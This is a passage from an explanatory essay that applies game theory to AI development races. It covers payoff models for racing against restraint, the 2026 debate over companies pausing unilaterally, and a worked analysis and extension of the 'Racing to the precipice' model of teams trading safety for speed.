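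A small change to the payoffs would break the tie between mutual restraint and racing alone. The payoffs deduct a point for the risks of racing only when both sides race, although a side that races alone also runs those risks. Deducting a point for racing alone as well would give a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation brings benefits such as shared safety research, and adding any extra value to mutual restraint would also break the tie.

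Not everyone grouped with this view thinks the incentives for cooperation are already in place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whose own model of unequal rivals includes a "Trust" region, cites Young's *Who's Driving?* alongside Katzke and Futerman as a case for the trust dilemma. But Young is more guarded in a passage quoted in the online report *Multipolar Trap*: "without intervention, AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma". On that reading, cooperation can last only if somebody acts to sustain it.

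### A pause is not the same as never building

The four-number model compares building superintelligence with never building it. A developer facing a warning sign is usually deciding only whether to pause. If both sides pause and then race anyway, the value of mutual restraint is the value of the later race, not 0.

Suppose the pause lowers the risk to j before the race resumes. With the payoffs of the main example, mutual restraint is then worth −9j, while racing alone at today's risk of 20% is worth −1.0. Each side therefore loses its incentive to race alone only if the pause lowers the risk to about 11% or less. If the engineers learned nothing during the pause, each side would still want to break it.

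Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect that slowing down would help. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. People who favour racing answer that safety research needs the newest systems, both to study and to do some of the research, so a pause would slow that research too. The type of game therefore depends as much on how much a pause would lower k as on k itself.

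### Whose risk, and whose system

The model also gives both sides the same k. If only one side discounts the danger, both may still race, as in the example of China's leaders and the American president. The two sides could also agree that AI is very dangerous but disagree about whose AI is the dangerous one. In the Time essay, Grace compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might be about to run.

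Say that each developer puts the risk from its own system at 8% and the risk from its rival's at 30%. With the other payoffs unchanged, racing alone is worth 0.2, mutual restraint 0, mutual racing −1.6 and restraining alone −3.4. That is a prisoner's dilemma, although both developers are afraid of a catastrophe and at least one of them is wrong about who is safer. A company that says it must stay at the frontier because it is more careful than its competitors is reasoning like the sprinter. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the stag-hunt view, because

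 it does not require anyone to deny the danger.

The last simplification is that the first system determines the outcome. In a comment under the post, its author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe, the game could become a harmony game. In the example, if each system has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe when both sides race is 36%. Mutual racing is then worth −3.24 and restraining alone is worth −2.6, so a side should hold back even if its rival races. With these payoffs, the game remains a stag hunt only for k between 10% and about 11%.

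Safety work that protects both sides can have a similar effect. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which the rival puts all its effort into speed and unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. A player that puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of coming first, but half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. In this case the player does best by going as slowly as possible. Grace doesn't consider the model very realistic, but offers it as evidence that intuitions about racing are unreliable.

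### How an assurance game ends in racing

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of an assurance game, and in the four-number model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't change that. The model assumes, as Abraham and colleagues' does, that a second racer adds no danger, so P − S equals (1 − k)(W − L)/2, which doesn't depend on D.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation. It concludes that the players race however large the catastrophe is, because winner and loser both suffer it and it therefore drops out of their calculations. In the four-number model, that is true only when the rival is racing. If the rival has stopped, D counts in full, because a side that also stops avoids the catastrophe altogether.

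A rational state has a reason to break an agreement if it expects the other state to break it. Knowing that the other is rational is therefore not enough for trust, though Katzke and Futerman suggest it might be. Promises aren't enough either. A state that secretly intends to race is still better off if its rival holds back (a payoff of −1.0 instead of −1.8 at a 20% risk), so it has a good reason to promise restraint.

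Doubts can also build on one another. Suppose A will hold back only if it is at least 44% sure that B will too. A is 80% sure that B fears a catastrophe enough to want a joint pause, but even then B will hold back only if it trusts A, which A thinks is 50% likely. A is therefore only 40% sure that B will hold back, so it races. B may reason the same way about A, in which case both end up in a race that neither wanted.

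Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They add that a country makes its opponent less likely to race by holding back itself. They may well be right, but a country can have reason to race without being certain that its opponent will. A government that must be at least 67% confident of its rival's restraint before holding back should race if it sees even a 34% chance that the rival will race, unless its own restraint would lower that chance.

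## The views that there is no dilemma

In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a developer that knows its rival is racing does better to race too. Some people think a developer should stop even if nobody else will, which makes it a harmony game. Others would race regardless and, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, would turn down a joint pause, which makes the game deadlock.

### If anyone builds it

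In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

In the last section's four-number model, this means that k, the chance that the builder loses control, is close to 100%. At exactly 100%, every outcome except mutual restraint is equally bad, so nobody would want to race alone. But if the rival is already racing, stopping saves no one, so a player who cannot influence the rival has no reason to stop.

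Slightly short of certainty, joining the race is actually the better choice. The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so joining gains (1 − k)(W − L)/2. With the payoffs used before (W = 1, L = −1, D = 9), that is simply 1 − k. At k = 95%, staying out is worth −8.60 and joining is worth −8.55. (None of the writers discussed in this section gives these figures. They and the other payoffs below come from applying the model to the writers' positions.)

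Almost anything could outweigh a gain of 0.05, including the cost of the data centres, a refusal to take part in something that will probably kill everybody, or a small chance of influencing the rival. Suppose that B will race if A does, but that if A stops, B will also stop with probability q. A should then stop if q is above 0.6%. This threshold is higher for someone who thinks superintelligence is less dangerous, rising to 31% if k is 20% and 68% if k is 5%.

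Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless don't ask any country to stop alone and lose ground. In a passage from their book quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, they ask for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none suffers for agreeing. This is consistent with their view of the danger, because if a rival's superintelligence would kill you anyway, only a joint halt can save you. A country that stops before the others also gives up the commercial and military uses of weaker systems.

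A second argument for harmony is that the prize may be worth nothing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a good plan for a superintelligence that does what its makers want. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that every known plan except not building superintelligence either hands control to the AI systems or is at least as bad. If he is right, winning safely may be no better than watching someone else win safely. W − L is then zero, and joining gains nothing even if k is low.

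### What a second racer adds

Harmony arises much more easily if the second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. The table gives one side's payoffs for three pairs of risks. Each pair lists the risk of catastrophe with one racer, then the risk with two.

| | 20%, then 40% | 5%, then 20% | 5%, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
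| It restrains alone (S) | −2.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Both race (P) | −3.6 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Game | harmony | chicken | prisoner's dilemma |

In the first column, a side should stay out whatever its rival does. It badly wants to avoid losing, but joining would double the chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as losing.

In the middle column, the danger from one racer is small enough that each side would like to race alone, but two racers are too dangerous. If A is convinced that B won't stop, A should give way and accept −1.4 instead of −1.8. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it won't stop. By giving way, though, A also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar outcome in the model of unequal rivals by Roussel and colleagues. In a region called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the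 laggard sprints.

With these payoffs, staying out is better only if a second racer would raise a 5% risk to about 16%, or a 20% risk to about 29%. If the racers' failures are independent, a second racer adds enough danger at 20%, as the last section showed, but at 5% the total reaches only just under 10%. When the risk is low, the rivals would also have to make each other more careless, for instance by leaving less time for testing. Enmity raises this threshold, so a side that puts defeat at −4 should join unless doing so would raise a 20% risk to about 47%.

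A developer can have less reason to join a race when more rivals are already in it. Suppose that four developers are racing, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth with the same chance is deciding whether to join. Joining would add only about four percentage points to the total risk, but the fifth developer would have only a one-in-five chance of winning. Staying out is worth −2.48 and joining −2.50, so it should narrowly prefer to stay out, whereas a developer facing only one rival should join at the same 5% risk.

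Staying out may also be less damaging than in the model, because the laggard partly depends on the frontrunner. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that American laboratories have already proved. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not do this. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead held finished models back for longer, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and the gap might even grow.

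Suppose restraint lowers a side's chance of coming first from 50% to 40%, rather than to zero. Staying out at a 20% risk is then worth −1.96 instead of −2.6, and joining is a mistake if a second racer raises the risk above about 22%. This is still far from Yudkowsky and Soares's position, because it depends on the leader slowing down and staying ahead.

All this treats the developers as equally dangerous, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its builders and the societies that govern it. If one developer is much more careful than the others, its entry could lower the total risk by making it less likely that a careless one arrives first. In the last section's example, where a developer puts its own risk at 8% and its rival's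 at 30%, the gain from joining is 1.8, more than twice the gain when both risks are 20%.

### The argument over stopping alone

That reasoning was central to a dispute in late 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called *Against SURA*, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Zvi quotes him, Alexander attacked the idea that companies worried about AI are morally obliged to stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. He also applied the label to demands that worried employees quit and that worried countries restrict AI on their own.

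Alexander prefers a global pause, his Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. He calls everything else Plan C. In the version Vitalik Buterin describes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the more careful companies build up as long a lead as they can, agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes superintelligent, and use the lead to work on safety. They release their system at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C.

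Alexander is therefore describing an assurance game, not deadlock or even a prisoner's dilemma. He ranks mutual restraint first, and his worst case is that the careful companies stop while the careless ones carry on. The players, however, have little confidence that the others will stop. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. At that risk, the model gives a confidence threshold of one third, so someone who thought the careless companies had less than a one-in-three chance of stopping would agree with him.

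His case for Plan C also depends on a careful winner being much safer than a careless one. He told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that a really good version of the plan had a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. The lead may be far shorter. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead time to use. Without a lead, a careful company could not pause before release and would be racing like the others.

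Zvi agrees that a global pause is the best plan and that Alexander is right to prepare for its failure. He concedes that Plan C would suffer if every careful company obeyed the call to stop. But he thinks that a few more people stopping, or quitting loudly, would help Plan A and might well help Plan C too. He thinks one developer's restraint can change what the others do, so a developer that stays out of the race doesn't necessarily receive the sucker's payoff, S.

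He also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. Treating this wrong as a penalty for racing lowers both T and P, because the penalty applies whatever the rival does. If it is large enough, the game becomes harmony even though the danger is the same. In the model, at a 20% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8, nearly the whole value of winning. Zvi says he isn't a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences), and he allows that a cost-benefit analysis could sometimes justify the act.

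Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that Plan C is effectively the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, because in both the good guys hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. He judges a plan by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and every developer can think of itself as the careful one, as the sprinter on thin ice does in Grace's story.

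Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces. Alexander wants mutual nuclear disarmament, but wouldn't ask one country to give up its weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace offers other cases. In one, a drug cartel is arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartel should reward the citizens.

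The two sets of analogies differ on the question behind the table. Ukraine's army protects Ukraine, and its surrender would not remove a danger comparable to the one Ukraine faces, whereas Pace's second militia adds another threat to the government. Pace also asks what an authority able to stop both groups should do, while Alexander asks what one side should do when no such authority exists. A person could consistently agree with Pace about what governments should do to AI companies and with Alexander about what a company should do if governments do nothing.

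### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thought that Alexander had chosen too easy a target. On 3 November 2026, he proposed in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments too. The company would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

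A company that paused temporarily would risk only the ground it lost while waiting. Suppose that this loss is a tenth of what it would lose by stopping for good. At a 20% risk, the temporary pause is worth trying if it has more than about a 4% chance of getting the rival to stop for good, compared with 31% for a permanent pause. At a 5% risk, the figures are 17% and 68%. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at 5%, so a rival that joined the pause would be tempted to break it, but its advantage would last only until the first company noticed and resumed.

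Irving also disputes what he takes to be Alexander's game theory, that a company's promise to stop only if its rivals stop ought to be easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because it seems to risk less. He says it is "not strictly easier". A company that makes a conditional promise has to decide later whether the condition has been met, using ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. For example, it may be unclear whether a rival has paused if it cancels one large run but continues with small experiments. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, and refine the definition with others later.

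Conditions can also make a promise empty. Anthropic had pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of them never would. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that, under a policy Anthropic loosened in 2026, the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on someone's judgment of what counts as significant.

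On 30 November Anthropic went some way towards what Irving wanted. It announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. But the end of the delay depended on Anthropic's own progress on security, not on whether anyone else did the same.

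The warning in Irving's plan that training will resume is credible in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, where a company prefers racing to being left behind. It is not credible in chicken or harmony, where a company would rather stay stopped even if its rival races. A company that believes a second racer would raise the risk from 20% to 40%, for example, would not want to resume, and a rival that knows this can ignore the deadline. The people most convinced that a company should stop whatever its rivals do are therefore the least able to use this threat.

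### When both sides would rather race

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, by contrast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, and he expected AI to improve nearly every part of life. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* later that year, he argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

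In the model, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint when (1 − k)(W + L)/2 is greater than kD. In the last section's example, the risk is 5% and the loser gains half as much as the winner (L = +0.5), so mutual racing is worth about 0.26 to each side. A side that stays out while the other builds gets 0.03, which is still slightly better than if neither had built. With these payoffs, both sides prefer mutual restraint once the risk exceeds about 8%.

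But in the same 2023 essay, Andreessen names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk of all. If losing is as bad as winning is good, W + L is zero and mutual racing is worth −kD, which can never be better than a pause worth 0. Deadlock between enemies therefore requires the pause itself to be harmful. At a 5% risk, the harm to each side would have to be at least 0.45, or nearly half the value of winning. At 1% it would have to be at least 0.09, and at zero any harm would be enough. So someone who fears a Chinese victory needs both a low estimate of the danger and the claim that delay leads to deaths to complete the argument.

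Both ideas were common in 2026. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", according to the New Indian Express. In the same weeks, ChinaTalk's podcast episode *ModelTalk* discussed how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. *Against Doom & Pause AI*, an undated essay by Gyges, takes a milder position. Gyges considers AI roughly as dangerous as physics or biology, perhaps more so, and wants society to manage it in similar ways. The essay argues against a long or permanent ban, and someone with that view might still accept a short pause after a bad test result.

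Others reach deadlock without assuming that AI is safe. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thinks a worldwide pause would do harm even if governments could achieve it, because enforcing it would require institutions that might produce a permanent global tyranny. In the model, if such a tyranny is as bad as extinction and the two rivals are enemies, mutual racing is better than a mutual pause whenever enforcement is more likely to end in tyranny than the race is to end in catastrophe.

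She also doubts that a pause would make AI safer. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical debates and toy experiments, with poor results. If nobody learned anything during a pause, both sides would later run the same race at the same risk, and any loss from waiting would make mutual restraint the worse outcome. But researchers in a 2026 pause could study existing models, which those before GPT-3 could not, so the history supports her less than she suggests.

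In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett worries about how long a pause would last. He contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, with others that became indefinite bans. He thinks a brief pause would be much better than an indefinite one, which would probably do more harm than good. Someone who agrees could rank a six-month pause above mutual racing and a permanent pause below it. Whether they are in an assurance game or a deadlock would then depend on the terms of the treaty.

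Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and compares the worry to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. Her reply to Barnett succeeds only if the danger from AI is substantial.

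The terms of an agreement could meet some of these objections. The supporter of a pause in Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on "green lines", the safety measures that would allow development to resume, and keep existing systems running in the meantime. That would reduce the losses from delay and make an indefinite ban less likely. Neither these terms nor better ways of verifying China's conduct would persuade a government that sees no danger, because it wouldn't want a pause even if China were certain to keep it.

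## The racing-to-the-precipice model

In every game so far, a developer either restrains or races. Real developers can also choose how careful to be, and may cut more corners when a rival is close. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. The three wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI competition build on it.

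### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which the paper assumes will transform the world. Each team starts with a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the danger, because only the winner's system ever runs. Each team's payoff is:

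- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − e if a rival wins safely
- 0 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it

A team's *enmity* towards its rivals is e. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 makes a rival's victory 40% as bad as a catastrophe. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory.

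μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 4, the most capable team possible has a four-point advantage over the least capable, and the weaker team can make up only a quarter of that by dropping every precaution. If μ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

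Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the frontrunner leads by a gap of Δ. If it chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ / e.

The frontrunner can therefore be no safer than Δ / e if it is to stay ahead, and it can choose total safety only if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 at enmity 1, 0.5 at enmity 0.4, and 1 at any enmity of 0.2 or less.

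To check the middle case, suppose the frontrunner chooses a safety level of 0.8. The laggard gets 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, by accepting defeat and almost 0.6 by overtaking, so it overtakes. If the frontrunner chooses 0.5 instead, the laggard gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to overtake. The frontrunner then wins, with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's safety level, which is 0.3 in this example. The laggard loses, so its carelessness never causes a catastrophe. But the laggard stays close enough to win if the frontrunner takes any more care, which keeps the frontrunner's safety level at 0.5.

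If the teams are exactly equal, the gap is zero and so is the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the other. If enmity is 1 and both teams start at total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that drops to 0.95 wins for certain and raises its expected payoff to 0.95. Its rival then drops to 0.9, and so on down to zero, where a catastrophe is certain and both get nothing. A team that became careful again at that point would lose to the reckless one.

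### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases that differ in what teams know about capabilities. In the public case, described above, every team knows every team's capability. In the private case, each team knows only its own. In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own. They thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

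With no information, every team chooses the same safety level s and has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. The cut also adds a risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety.

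With private information, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams take more care because they are likely to win without skimping on safety.

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in several races, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
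|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the second row, two teams that know nothing are perfectly safe. If one of them lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about five percentage points, which is worth about 0.05. But it would also run a 10% risk of catastrophe in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. This would reduce its expected payoff by 0.05, so it would gain nothing overall.

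When capabilities are public, the same two teams sometimes discover that they are nearly level. In about one race in ten, the gap is below 0.1, which puts the chance of a catastrophe over 90%. The paper calls this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information.

The paper's formulas only partly support the claim in its abstract that the danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Ignorance is never worse than the other two cases. But in the third row, making private capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when enmity and μ are low.

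When skill matters a lot, public information is more dangerous than private information. Only weak teams take risks when information is private, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. If information is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. For two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 8% with private information and 23% with public information.

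In *A model of AI development*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader welcomed it as something to show people who complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was too secretive. But the paper supports secrecy only in some races, and it warns in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Some recent models also show drawbacks to secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), less timely information pushes rivals further into danger.

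### More teams, more skill, less enmity

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams have no information about capabilities, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness and takes less care.

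With private information, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Below a μ of about 3.8, extra teams raise the risk instead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams in most situations. They would split teams only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

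Fragmentation is also dangerous in a newer model, but by a different mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool, they put more of it into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though their expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. That can't happen in the 2013 model, because the worst payoff there is 0 and a team can never regret winning.

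A higher μ lowers the risk in every case. Nobody can change how much skill matters in building a particular technology, but "Racing to the Precipice" suggests steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gives teams little advantage. Reducing enmity between teams also always lowers the risk, and they can do this by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or joining forces.

Bova and colleagues worked out the effect of one such measure, a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. A company then has less to lose if a rival wins. Suppose enmity is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, so the frontrunner's safety level is 0.5. If both companies pledge half the prize to causes that each considers exactly as good as a rival's victory, effective enmity falls to 0.25 and the safety level rises to 0.8. However, the winner would have to keep its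 promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### If a catastrophe is worse than losing

At enmity 1, a catastrophe is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. The paper's most alarming graphs use this value. Many people who dread a rival's victory would still prefer it to human extinction, but the model has no separate parameter for how much worse extinction would be.

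It is easy to add one, though the paper does not. Let a catastrophe be worth −C instead of 0, and leave the other payoffs alone. If the frontrunner chooses safety level s, the laggard gets just under (s − Δ) − (1 − s + Δ)C by overtaking and (1 − e)s − (1 − s)C by accepting defeat. Overtaking is better when

(1 + C)(s − Δ) > (1 + C − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ(1 + C) / e.

The frontrunner's highest sustainable safety level is therefore (1 + C) times the level given by the original formula, up to a maximum of 1.

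Suppose enmity is 1, a catastrophe has a payoff of −9, and the gap is 0.2. The formula then gives 2, so the frontrunner can choose total safety. To overtake it, the laggard would have to accept a 20% risk of catastrophe, for an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0. Losing has a payoff of 0, so the laggard stays behind.

With a gap of 0.02, however, the laggard can overtake a perfectly safe frontrunner by accepting a risk of just over 2%, for an expected payoff of about 0.80 (0.98 − 0.02 × 9). The frontrunner has to cut its own precautions to keep its lead, and the laggard stops trying to overtake only when the frontrunner's safety level has fallen to 0.2. At that point the laggard's expected payoff is −7.2 whether it overtakes or not. Each small cut was worth making, but together they leave an 80% chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good.

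Adding the cost C has the same effect as dividing enmity by 1 + C. The original model can therefore represent a very costly catastrophe, but only as low enmity. In the earlier four-number model's terms, enmity equals (W − L)/(W + D). Someone who values victory at 1, defeat at −1 and catastrophe at −9 has an enmity of 0.2. If defeat is worth −4, enmity is 0.5, and it reaches 1 only if defeat is as bad as the catastrophe. The enmity of real developers and governments depends on their motives, which can't be determined from the model.

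Making a catastrophe more harmful lowers its probability, but the average harm can still rise. For two teams with public capabilities, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 67% to 9.7% when C rises from 0 to 9, and to 1.0% when C rises to 99. But the average harm, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its harm compared with a safe victory, rises from 0.67 to 0.97 and then to 1.0. The teams become more careful only in proportion to what they stand to lose, and some races are still too close for the teams to be careful.

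### Small cuts and large ones

These results seem to contradict the case for a stag hunt, in which a severe enough catastrophe removes the temptation to race alone. The results differ because a developer in the stag hunt must either stop or accept a fixed risk, while a team in this model can take just enough risk to win.

Consider two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 and a catastrophe that costs 9. Let each choose only between total safety and a single cut in safety, and let each have an even chance of winning if they choose the same. Their payoffs (again calculated here from the extended model) depend on the size of the cut:

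| | The cut adds a 2% risk | The cut adds a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay safe (R) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It cuts alone (T) | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Both cut (P) | 0.31 | −0.93 |
| It stays safe alone (S) | −0.18 | −1.35 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

With the same teams, prize and catastrophe, the small cut creates a prisoner's dilemma and the large cut creates a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of about 30%. The dividing line between the two games is a risk of 5%. Roussel and colleagues allow only the large cut in their two-country model, in which a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They included only these two options because they think governments decide this way.

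They may be right about a decision to halt training after a warning sign. But developers can adjust how many weeks they test a model, or how many engineers they assign to security, in much smaller steps. So developers might keep an agreement to stop training but steadily erode an agreement to test carefully. A pause with exceptions for small experiments could erode in the same way.

Teams in the model cannot choose to stop. A team that chooses total safety still builds its AI, only more slowly, and still wins if its lead is long enough. Total safety may not be an option for a developer that doesn't know how to make its next system safe, however slowly it works.

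### What critics have questioned

Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in *A model of AI development* compared AI races to bank runs. Depositors leave their money in a bank as long as they expect others to, and rush to withdraw it if they expect a run. An AI race like this would be an assurance game, in which either every team is careful or every team rushes. The commenter wasn't sure that a realistic model would behave this way, and Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't. They find a single outcome for each race, so trust alone can't make the teams more careful.

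Another commenter objected that the paper counts what a company gains by skimping on safety but leaves out the damage that accidents do to its reputation. Cars have airbags, the commenter pointed out, because manufacturers and customers care about more than price. The commenter argued that modelers can get any result they want by including competitive pressures and ignoring cooperative ones. The objection is fair for small accidents that hurt the company responsible, but it has less force for a catastrophe that no customers survive.

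*Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reproduces a related comment by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety always comes at the expense of capability. If AI developed through long and frequent work with people, for example, a safer system might also be more useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions. A participant replied that there is less need to intervene where good incentives already exist, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases where they don't.

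The post also argues that a team spending nothing on safety would often prefer a lower chance of winning a more valuable world. This holds if a careful team still has some chance of winning. But in the 2013 model, a team that takes more care than an equally capable, completely reckless rival is certain to lose, and the rival then causes the catastrophe anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues object to this certainty because research involves luck, and the better team doesn't always finish first. They add a measure of *decisiveness*, which determines how much a higher score improves a team's chance of winning. As decisiveness becomes very large, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. At low decisiveness, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, and the teams are much safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the early years of work on the atomic bomb, when estimates of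 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results.

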